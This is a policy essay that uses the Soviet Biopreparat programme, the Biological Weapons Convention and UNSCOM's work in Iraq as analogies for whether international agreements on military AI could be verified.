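# Biopreparat's civilian cover as an analogy for dual-use AI

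## How the Soviet Union hid bioweapons work in civilian institutes

In 1974 the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an agency that officially made vaccines and medicines but did much of the country's secret work on biological weapons. Moscow had signed the treaty banning such weapons two years earlier. People who write about artificial intelligence cite this episode, or more often just the treaty or biotechnology in general, to argue that nobody can cleanly separate or inspect civilian and military AI, or that any agreement on AI needs the inspections this treaty lacked. Both arguments start from the fact that AI, like biology, is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. In this report, compute means the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. Weights are the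 numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

### What the treaty bans

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The treaty covers any microbe or toxin of a type, or in a quantity, that has no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden germs. So the same anthrax culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory, depending on how much of it there is and what its owners intend to do with it.

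A rule based on intentions doesn't go out of date when somebody creates a new pathogen, but intentions are hard to see. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), points out that the fermenters used to make medicines, dairy products and alcohol could also be used to make weapons, and that weapons buildings reveal very little from the outside. Even inside, it is almost as hard to tell peaceful work from military work.

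The Biological Weapons Convention gave no country the right to inspect another's facilities. Britain's draft had banned weapons research and included ways to verify compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013). A suspicious government could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When Moscow ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons.

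### Setting up Biopreparat

The Soviet army had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, but by the late 1960s it was in trouble. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that some officers in the Ministry of Defence thought the programme solved no military problem and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was in even worse shape, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's, had suppressed genetics for decades while Western laboratories were learning to splice genes.

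Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used the military's interest in weapons to win support for Soviet biology. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party leadership that national defence required weapons based on modern biotechnology. Former colleagues credit him with the remark that the leadership would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure he said it, but several scientists who knew the programme said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the power and the research money. If they are right, civilian biology was one founder's purpose for the weapons programme as well as its cover.

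The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, listened to Ovchinnikov but left military questions to the General Staff. Yefim Smirnov, an army physician and general who had run the weapons programme since the 1950s, made the case there. Ovchinnikov gave him an argument to use against the sceptics, which was that the Americans would surely turn genetic engineering into weapons. The United States had publicly given up its own programme in November 1969. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told his colleagues that this was a lie and that the Americans had merely moved the work into private companies and universities. The Soviet Union was itself about to hide weapons work in civilian institutes.

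A top-secret edict ordered the new bioweapons effort in 1971. A 1973 decree provided for Biopreparat, which is why some histories give that year as its founding, but the civilian administration of the microbiological industry formally created it in April 1974. Another edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which would have provided an ordinary explanation for new institutes.

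Biopreparat belonged to that civilian administration on the organisation chart. But *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that the Ministry of Defence paid for it and a lieutenant general ran it. According to Smithson, the army's Fifteenth Directorate, which Smirnov headed until 1985, supervised the work and supplied most of the staff. Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, was an army colonel who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, but he never wore his uniform. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the two internal passports he carried, one showing his military rank and the other identifying him as a civilian employee.

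Estimates of Biopreparat's staff range from 30,000 to 40,000 at the low end to more than 50,000, spread over some 40 sites. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, his testimony to the US Congress, Alibek (1998) said he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees, in a weapons programme of over 60,000 people. Smithson estimates that about 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked in the weapons programme, out of 65,000 people across all the agencies involved. The personnel records are still secret, and the estimates differ in whom they count. Some may include everyone on the payroll, even those who made antibiotics. Biopreparat is also easily confused with the whole programme, which included the army's own institutes and parts of the ministries of health and agriculture. Smithson relies partly on Alibek, so the match between their numbers is weaker confirmation than a match between independent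 estimates would be.

### How the cover worked

The strongest part of Biopreparat's cover was its real civilian work. Many of its plants made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for Soviet customers and for export, so even foreigners could buy its medicines. By the late 1980s, the network controlled the country's production of vaccines and antibiotics.

The civilian share of the work is harder to estimate. The University of Maryland slides put it at 15% of an institute's work, done as cover, for instance to give the institute something to tell the local population. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, a short reference page, describes the staff as split about evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes". These figures aren't comparable, because the 15% is a share of work, apparently at the research institutes, while the even split is a share of people across the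 agency. Cures and antidotes can also be military work, since an army that plans to spread a disease wants to protect its own soldiers from it. Neither source explains where its figure comes from. Together they support the view that real civilian output was substantial, probably a small part of the work at the secret institutes and a much larger part at the factories.

Biopreparat also needed explanations for its research that other scientists would accept. Smallpox is the clearest case. International agreement allowed only two laboratories to hold the virus, one of them in Moscow. Alibek testified that in the late 1980s he oversaw a plan to move the official Soviet collection to Vector, Biopreparat's virus institute in Siberia, so that Vector would have an innocent explanation for work it was already doing. The institute would describe its genetic research as vaccine development. Alibek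 doubted that foreign experts would believe this. Yet in 1998, after reading new Russian publications on the same subject, even he admitted that each paper could be justified as defence or vaccine research and that he couldn't be certain what the government intended.

Biopreparat also gave most of its staff a false account of their work, which it called a legend. The open legend was that an institute did civilian work. People who had to know more were told the closed legend, that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only those with a special clearance were officially told that the weapons were offensive. According to the Maryland slides, this was 30 of the 4,200 people at Vector. Smithson, who interviewed over a hundred scientists from the programme, found that information was restricted even among the people who knew, and few ever learned the full scope of the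 work in their own institute. New recruits found it odd that they weren't allowed to discuss their work with the laboratory next door. One scientist vomited within minutes of hearing what the research was for.

It is unclear how many people the cover fooled. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said you would have to be barely weaned not to understand. Biopreparat scientists have also said that nobody told them about the treaty, but Alibek was told in his first weeks at the Omutninsk plant in 1975. A KGB officer explained to him that there was a treaty, that the Soviet Union had signed it, and that the Americans were cheating. The conversation took five minutes, and Alibek writes that no official ever raised a question of ethics with him again. *Pravda* reported to the public that the treaty had come into force but left out the article setting out what it bans.

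The biological programme was also kept secret from much of the Soviet state, including senior officials. It had a higher classification than the nuclear programme because, as Zilinskas explains, nuclear weapons were legal and biological weapons were about to become illegal. Institutes had post office box numbers for addresses, and each had two KGB departments to watch the staff and guard the records.

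The last part of the cover was a type of factory that did other work in peacetime but could quickly begin making weapons if war was coming. Soviet planners called this mobilisation capacity. The state began building such plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk in the late 1950s, before Biopreparat existed, and handed both to the new agency in 1974. Omutninsk made pesticides, its guards wore no uniforms, and schoolchildren played in one part of the compound. According to Alibek and Handelman, the workers on the pesticide line had no idea why young university graduates kept arriving to learn the job. The graduates were officers, learning to grow dangerous microbes by practising on harmless ones at industrial scale.

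An inspector in that building would have found people making pesticide. Other laboratories in the compound would have been harder to explain, and Smithson reports that some Biopreparat and army sites produced weapons material continuously in peacetime. But at plants that were on standby, the violation consisted mostly of a plan for wartime production and the readiness to carry it out.

### Stepnogorsk

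The plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, combined these elements. The town already had a civilian biotechnology factory called Progress. In 1982 construction began behind it on a second plant, given the nondescript name Scientific Experimental and Production Base. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe it as one of six standby plants in the Biopreparat system, built for large-scale production in a total war.

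Besides hiding the weapons plant, the civilian Progress factory supplied its heat, its electricity and many of its specialists. A former deputy director of Progress ran the weapons plant during construction, and Alibek took over at the end of 1983. Progress in turn adopted a better process for making ethanol that the weapons plant had developed. The weapons plant also produced vaccines, diagnostic tests, herbicides and medicines on an experimental basis. Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, and some of them held military rank. The plant never ran at full capacity, because that was planned only for wartime.

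Smithson notes that, apart from some bunkers, the outside of the buildings showed little sign of weapons work. From overhead, the site looked like one biotechnology complex next to another. It could pass for a medicines factory from the air, but converting it to civilian production proved difficult. In 1989 the authorities decided to convert some of the lines to products such as insulin, but funding ended when the Soviet Union broke up. Independent Kazakhstan then tried to turn the site into a drug company. American specialists who visited in 1997 concluded that the buildings fell short of international pharmaceutical standards and, without heavy investment, would suit only goods that don't need a sterile environment. Years of neglect had probably made the problem worse.

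### What the West knew, and when

For most of the programme's life, Western intelligence knew little about it and misread some of the evidence it had. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical of biological weapons and kept some capability mainly to retaliate. This fairly described the sceptics in the Ministry of Defence, but it was wrong within about two years. American analysts had photographs of the main open-air test site, an island in the Aral Sea, from 1957. They declined to call it a biological test site, partly because its layout wasn't similar enough to American ones.

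*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which calls the intelligence from the 1970s, when Biopreparat was created, "meager and often of dubious value". Intelligence improved in the 1980s. Analysts identified at least seven military sites and worked out, largely from scientific publications, that the Soviet Union was trying to engineer pathogens genetically. They also noticed the heavy investment in biotechnology that had begun in 1974. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, later said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence.

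The strongest clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from an institute in Sverdlovsk after somebody failed to replace a ventilation filter. Some 70 people died. The institute belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat. Within ten days a local official was telling doctors that the victims had eaten contaminated meat. The authorities kept mourners away from the funerals and bulldozed or repaved large parts of the military complex. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants, including a physician whose colleagues had said the symptoms didn't fit bad meat.

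Washington protested repeatedly. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty, and between 1986 and 1988 a senior Soviet medical official told audiences in Geneva and the United States that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Foreign governments had no right to visit the site, so they had to weigh an implausible explanation against second-hand testimony, and the argument lasted more than a decade. Even those who interpreted the outbreak correctly learned only about a military institute, not about the civilian network. Some of the institute's work soon moved into that network when, from 1984, the army transferred core specialists and equipment from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk.

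Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, exposed the agency's cover when he defected to Britain in October 1989. (Zilinskas dates this to March.) He told his debriefers what the agency was for, and in May 1990 the American and British governments confronted Moscow in private. Alibek took the draft of the official denial to the Soviet foreign ministry, where the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told Alibek he knew that "none of what is written here is true". Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Western leaders that his country had no biological weapons. Smithson writes that Gorbachev had personally approved a five-year plan for developing new ones in 1987.

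Foreign experts began visiting selected sites in 1991, and the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of that year. In January 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, and in April he banned the work by decree. Alibek left for the United States that autumn and gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of Biopreparat.

### What the evidence rests on

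Almost all of this account comes from people who used to work in the programme. Zilinskas says that the Soviet documents on the offensive programme remain classified and that the officers who ran it have either said nothing or denied it. He and Leitenberg based their history largely on interviews, including about a dozen with former weapons scientists. Even managers at Biopreparat weren't cleared to know how the top decisions were made. The account of Ovchinnikov's famous memorandum, for instance, comes from Pasechnik, who never read it but heard the gist from friends.

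The documentary record is thin, but a few papers have got out. The most useful belonged to Vitaly Kataev, an aide to the party secretary in charge of the defence industry. According to the University of Maryland slides, they show that by November 1986 the Politburo was discussing how to destroy its stockpiles, because it expected a coming treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors.

Alibek is the most quoted witness, but his testimony needs some care. He describes a 1988 meeting about loading disease agents onto the SS-18 missile, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that no such system was ever completed or tested. American officials also thought he exaggerated how much material the programme made, although visitors to Stepnogorsk were astonished by the plant's capacity. His account of the organisation and its cover stories is more reliable, because Pasechnik, other former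 staff and the buildings in Kazakhstan all support it.

The Russian government has taken back much of Yeltsin's admission. Its diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat in 1992, and in 1998 a general who had headed the Fifteenth Directorate told a newspaper that his own computer analysis pointed to sabotage. Under Vladimir Putin, officials have maintained that the whole programme was defensive. The army's biological institutes have stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

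## The view that civilian and military AI cannot be separated or inspected

Biopreparat's factories could pass as civilian because making medicines and biological weapons takes much the same equipment. Several writers on arms control think AI has a similar problem, and some think it rules out any treaty limiting military AI. Two political scientists, Vaynman and Volpe (2023), give the most careful version of the argument in *Dual Use Deception*. They point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why some agreements work and others fail. They think two other properties of the technology explain much of the difference.

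### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily observers can tell the military use of a technology from the civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly somebody could convert one into the other. For example, a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. Biopreparat isn't one of their examples, but its standby factories would be hard to distinguish by all these criteria, since they looked like ordinary plants, used ordinary equipment and existed to be converted quickly.

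Low distinguishability creates the detection problem, in which governments struggle to gather enough information to notice a violation. If satellite photographs can't show what a building is for, other governments need either better spies or inspectors who can go inside.

Integration is how widely a country uses a technology across its armed forces and its economy. High integration creates the disclosure problem, the risk that inspections reveal military or commercial secrets outside the agreement. If two countries agreed to limit armed drones, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none were building armed ones. But they would also learn how the country could produce its other military drones in a war, and perhaps how its companies design their power systems. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the host's tanks or aircraft.

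A government can usually let inspectors in if violations are hard to see, or rely on satellites if inspectors would pose a security risk. When a technology has both problems, letting inspectors in increases the security risk, and keeping them out makes violations harder to detect.

### Four combinations

Since about 1970, long-range missiles have been easy to distinguish from space rockets and have had few uses. In 1964, however, when the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on missiles, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries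 agreed on their first limits on these missiles.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but they have few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depends on inspectors. Governments accepted inspections because the inspectors would see little outside the nuclear industry. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspections for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

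Naval vessels, by contrast, are easy to distinguish and in use everywhere. The Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size and number of warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship while it was still in the shipyard.

Since 1953, military uses of biotechnology have been hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology has been very widely used, at least in the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect arms control agreements on technologies in it to fail. They also put cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology in this group. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only case they found of countries reaching an agreement on such a technology.

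The best evidence for this view is probably the history of satellites, because the technology changed while the negotiating countries stayed the same. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections, since American intelligence could tell early military satellites from scientific ones. Telling them apart became much harder during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and companies had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. That round had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations, and the same two governments signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979.

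### What they infer from the Soviet violation

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian uses of biotechnology as hard to distinguish throughout its modern history, but say it became more integrated into the civilian economy. The discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 laid the foundation for this, and the arrival of practical genetic engineering in 1973 greatly widened the range of uses. By 2000, regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs.

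They discuss the Soviet violation in general terms, as something other countries found hard to detect. They conclude that the treaty clearly needed intrusive inspections, but that these would have exposed defensive research and trade secrets. Insisting on them, they add, would probably have made the negotiations fail. They suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems.

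They don't develop this suggestion, and the history of the Soviet programme only partly supports it. The Soviet leadership ordered its new bioweapons effort in 1971, before signing the treaty, so the treaty didn't cause it. Without a treaty, Moscow would have had less reason to hide the work in civilian institutes, and Western governments might have been less complacent. But they would also have had no agreed rule to cite when they confronted Moscow in 1990. The Americans lost little by complying, because they had already given up biological weapons in 1969 for their own reasons. A country that complied with an AI agreement might lose more. If it stopped work that it would otherwise have done, and its rival secretly carried on, it could fall behind.

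### From biotechnology to AI

Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI at the end of their article. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so telling them apart would require access to their inner workings. They also expect AI to spread through armed forces and economies as a component of many other things. Governments would therefore fear that even a limited look at their algorithms could expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", even once people understand much better what AI can do.

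*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a more technical version of the detection problem. Fujimoto and Benz point out that inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, for instance, inspectors told a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet give evidence that every expert would accept. Fujimoto and Benz, whose main comparison is with nuclear weapons, treat this as a solvable research problem that AI scientists should help with.

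Vaynman and Volpe suggest that countries might do better to regulate behaviour instead of capability. A treaty could ban certain actions, and its members would watch for their effects without needing to know which capabilities each country had. Vaynman and Volpe's own data include a precedent, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. They admit that other countries can respond only after the damage is done, but think the risk may be tolerable.

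How tolerable a ban on use alone would be depends on the damage an attack could do. It might work for an AI-guided attack that everybody can see and trace to its source, but it would do nothing about a dangerous system that a country had built and not yet used. Biopreparat would have been legal under such a ban until somebody used its weapons.

### How well the evidence supports the forecast

The forecast about AI is much less well supported than the theory behind it. Vaynman and Volpe wrote detailed case studies of 24 technologies, with ratings for each period and a history of the negotiations. AI isn't one of the 24 and gets only a short discussion in the conclusion.

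The paper doesn't rate AI itself, but a table in its appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers, which modern AI depends on, low distinguishability and high integration, the dead-zone combination. However, the table covers technologies deliberately left out of the study because they are components or means of production rather than weapons. The paper calls the table a "quick coding", gives no reasons for the individual ratings, and warns against using such cases as evidence for the theory. Nobody has seriously tried to negotiate limits on semiconductors or vacuum pumps, mostly because nobody had much to gain from them, so the lack of a treaty doesn't show that one would be impossible to verify. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same two properties more closely to large clusters of AI chips and reaches a different answer, placing them uneasily between missiles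 and biotechnology.

Vaynman and Volpe describe the biotechnology case as only "moderate" support for their theory, partly because the theory implies that the treaty should hardly have been possible. They rate biotechnology's civilian integration as high but its military integration as low, because biological weapons stayed with specialised units and had few missions.

Chemical technology gets the same two ratings as biotechnology: its military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and its weapons have few military uses while its civilian uses are everywhere. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has some of the most intrusive inspections in arms control. The paper attributes the difference to the state of the two industries. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors and had fewer valuable secrets left by the 1990s, and they helped write procedures that let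 a host lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology companies had more to hide and fought inspections. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the history of the negotiations and not from the two ratings. No one could have predicted from the ratings alone which treaty would get inspectors.

The dates also fit poorly with the claim that industrial secrecy kept inspections out of the treaty. Negotiators had left them out by 1972, but Vaynman and Volpe write that commercial interest in genetic engineering grew after 1973 and that the first genetically engineered drug won American approval in 1982. The drafters may have seen some of this coming, and drug companies already had secrets to protect. But industrial secrecy better explains the collapse of the last major effort to add verification, which the Georgetown Security Studies Review dates to 2001. For the original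 omission, Vaynman and Volpe also point to a misjudgment by American officials, who saw little military value in biological weapons and assumed that the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

None of this moves AI out of the dead zone. If anything, AI looks worse than biotechnology in one respect, since armies already want it for far more than one specialised weapon. But the chemical case shows that a technology can be inspected even when it is very common in industry and its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. So anyone arguing that AI can't be inspected has to show that its secrets are more like those of biotechnology companies than those of chemical companies, or that its military uses are too widespread for any government to let inspectors near them. The second claim seems easier to defend, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with biotechnology.

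### Thresholds, politics and cheating

James Lewis reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he argues that calls for an international agreement on AI are premature. He was responding to calls renewed after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis discusses the dual-use problem in biology, though not Biopreparat, and recalls that earlier efforts to restrict biological weapons even considered limits on breweries.

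Lewis also mentions an American attack on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link the plant to biological weapons. The allegation, made in 1998, in fact concerned chemical weapons. The example still illustrates the detection problem. Outsiders failed to recognise the weapons work behind Biopreparat's civilian production, while in Lewis's account the Americans made the opposite error and mistook a medicines factory for a weapons plant.

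Lewis's more original argument is that nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose numerical limits for a treaty that would stay meaningful. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among countries that export missile technology, uses a missile's range and the weight it can carry. His other reasons are political. China and Russia seem unwilling to negotiate seriously, and the great powers don't share a sense of danger like the one that followed the Cuban missile crisis. He would rather supplement existing agreements such as the Biological Weapons Convention than write a new one for AI. These are reasons to think an agreement is unlikely now, though a frightening accident could change several of them, and they don't show that AI is impossible to inspect.

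Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and predict that China would sign an AI agreement intending to break it. They support this with the general Soviet record of violating arms control treaties, especially on nuclear weapons, and with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. They don't mention Biopreparat or the bioweapons treaty, although the episode would suit their argument better than most of the examples they use. Their point about detection is that the same model can draft a legal document in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with nothing for an inspector to count. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this passage.)

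The victors had inspectors in Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the inspectors struggled to tell military from civilian machinery in a country with 7,000 factories to watch, and one company made artillery under cover of railway work. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that the other countries knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond. Better inspections would not have fixed this failure of enforcement.

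Their proposal is hard to reconcile with their claim that computing power can't be inspected or capped. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, including access through cloud services and even chips that have already been sold. Enforcing this would require knowing where the chips are and who is using them. They concede that current controls don't stop all restricted chips, and cite a case in Singapore in which prosecutors accused three men of lying about where servers containing such chips were going. Keeping chips from a rival requires some of the same information as a treaty, although it has the advantage of not needing the rival's consent.

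### What Anthropic let METR publish

A recent review of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives some idea of how the disclosure problem might look in practice. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. The reviewers didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

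METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted material, but it was difficult to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and outside readers can't check which is best.

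This was a voluntary review of a company, not a treaty inspection, and it had nothing to do with separating civilian from military work. Anthropic agreed to let METR in and could set conditions. A treaty inspector might answer to a rival government, and secrets would then be lost as soon as the inspector saw them, even if the published report left them out. Still, METR did see the evidence, and the redactions didn't stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's judgement that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says the models may plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already.

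## The view that the treaty failed because nobody could inspect

Other writers blame the Soviet violation on the lack of inspections, not on the technology. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) apply this lesson to AI, and are among the few who name Biopreparat in doing so. They compare international rules on nuclear energy, nuclear arsenals, chemical weapons, biological weapons and arms-related exports. They call Biopreparat the most significant breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and think nobody detected it because the treaty relied on countries' own reports and had no real verification. They conclude that an AI agreement will need strong verification, and suggest on-site inspections, short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspected sites, and continuous monitoring.

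Biopreparat is certainly weak evidence against inspections. It faced none while it was secret, so its history can't show whether inspectors would have caught it or been fooled.

The paper's other cases, Iran and Syria, are of only limited help because neither country hid its weapons work in an industry as ordinary as medicine or animal feed. Iran had accepted nuclear inspections, yet an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002, and the inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. The best evidence on weapons work hidden in ordinary industries comes from the last year of the Soviet Union, from Russia and from Iraq.

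### Visiting Biopreparat

In 1990, under American and British pressure, Gorbachev invited experts from both countries to visit Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who took part in the visits on both sides of the Atlantic, describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Before the first visit, negotiators had to settle which sites the experts would see, how long they could stay, what they could record and even which vaccinations they needed. Kelly says the delay gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare their cover stories.

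The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials kept them out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers, citing quarantine rules that Kelly considers spurious. At Vector, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Alibek had wanted an innocent explanation for this work, and the officials still didn't have a good one. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

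These stories didn't convince the visitors, who had picked the four institutes because Pasechnik knew them well and who checked what the officials told them against intelligence. Alibek, who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed the deception. A team without a defector's help might have accepted more of the explanations.

Gorbachev's invitation had no conditions, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the old American weapons programme. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict equipment, and claimed the Americans had merely mothballed their programme.

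In September 1992 the American, British and Russian governments formalised the visits in the Trilateral Agreement. Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. American and British teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. Because the agreement allowed only four sites in each round, the two sides argued about what counted as a site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other organisations that worried the visitors occupied neighbouring buildings, and the Russians would open those buildings only if the visitors gave up another site on their list.

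Kelly reports that Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all showed signs of what had gone on there since 1975. These included hardened production buildings, safety equipment far beyond what the current work needed, and room for lines to fill weapons. Inspectors at the standby plants could see that the buildings were designed for more than pesticide, even though they couldn't see the plans for wartime production.

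The process broke down over what Russia wouldn't show or explain. The visitors never got into the army's own biological institutes, and Kelly considered Biopreparat only the periphery of the programme. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave the Russians a confidential account of their own past weapons work. The account Russia gave six months later fell well short of what they had expected. Rules under discussion would have limited future visits to two days and to objectives that both sides had agreed in advance. Western governments also had other disputes with Moscow that looked easier to resolve. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process, and Washington never replied.

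Kelly thinks the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites and provided evidence of Soviet violations up to 1991, though no "smoking gun". The visits couldn't establish whether Russia had stopped. They are therefore fairly good evidence that experts can recognize a weapons program behind a civilian cover once they are inside the right building, but they do little to show that experts can find that building on their own.

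### Al Hakam

Iraq is a better test of what inspectors can do without a defector, because inspectors there built much of their case before they had one. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that it did. Iraq's Al Hakam plant had been so secret that, according to the United Nations (2005), nobody identified it as a weapons site before the war and the coalition didn't bomb it. Iraq now declared it as a civilian factory making protein for animal feed.

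At first the cover worked on the inspectors too. They visited the plant, Al Hakam, after Iraq declared it in 1991 or 1992 (United Nations, 2003). The products Iraq showed them were professionally made, and according to an article from the Middle East Policy Council, the inspectors had no apparent reason for doubt. In 1994 an internal UNSCOM report concluded that the plant could not be used to make biological weapons. This infuriated UNSCOM's own weapons analysts, according to a former official cited in the chronology CBW Events.

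Iraq's purchases exposed its biological weapons program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, in autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to match the equipment and supplies Iraq had acquired against what Iraq said it had done with them. It also asked the governments of supplier countries what they knew.

Iraq's most suspicious purchase was growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The *Note by the Secretary-General* to the United Nations Security Council (April 1995) reports that Iraq imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, supposedly for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the material for only four or five years. It also came in drums of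 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally get packages of a kilogram or less because the contents spoil soon after opening.

Inspectors could account for only about 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to hospitals in various regions, where rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, which was suspicious. Iraq produced some supporting documents but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

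Al Hakam didn't fit its stated purpose either. Iraq had planned costly air filters for a building that supposedly housed animals for feeding trials, and had guarded the site like a military one. It claimed to have been building one of the largest plants of its kind in the world, but couldn't produce any public announcement about it. It had also falsified the paperwork for a fermenter, naming a different site as the destination. After interviewing more than 50 Iraqis, UNSCOM concluded that Al Hakam was a dedicated weapons plant, and told Iraq so in February 1995. Iraq denied everything, and in March it repeated that its whole programme had been defensive research by ten people.

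On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad on 7 August and received asylum in Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and on 20 August inspectors obtained a large cache of documents. These dates come from the United Nations' second *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), published in October.

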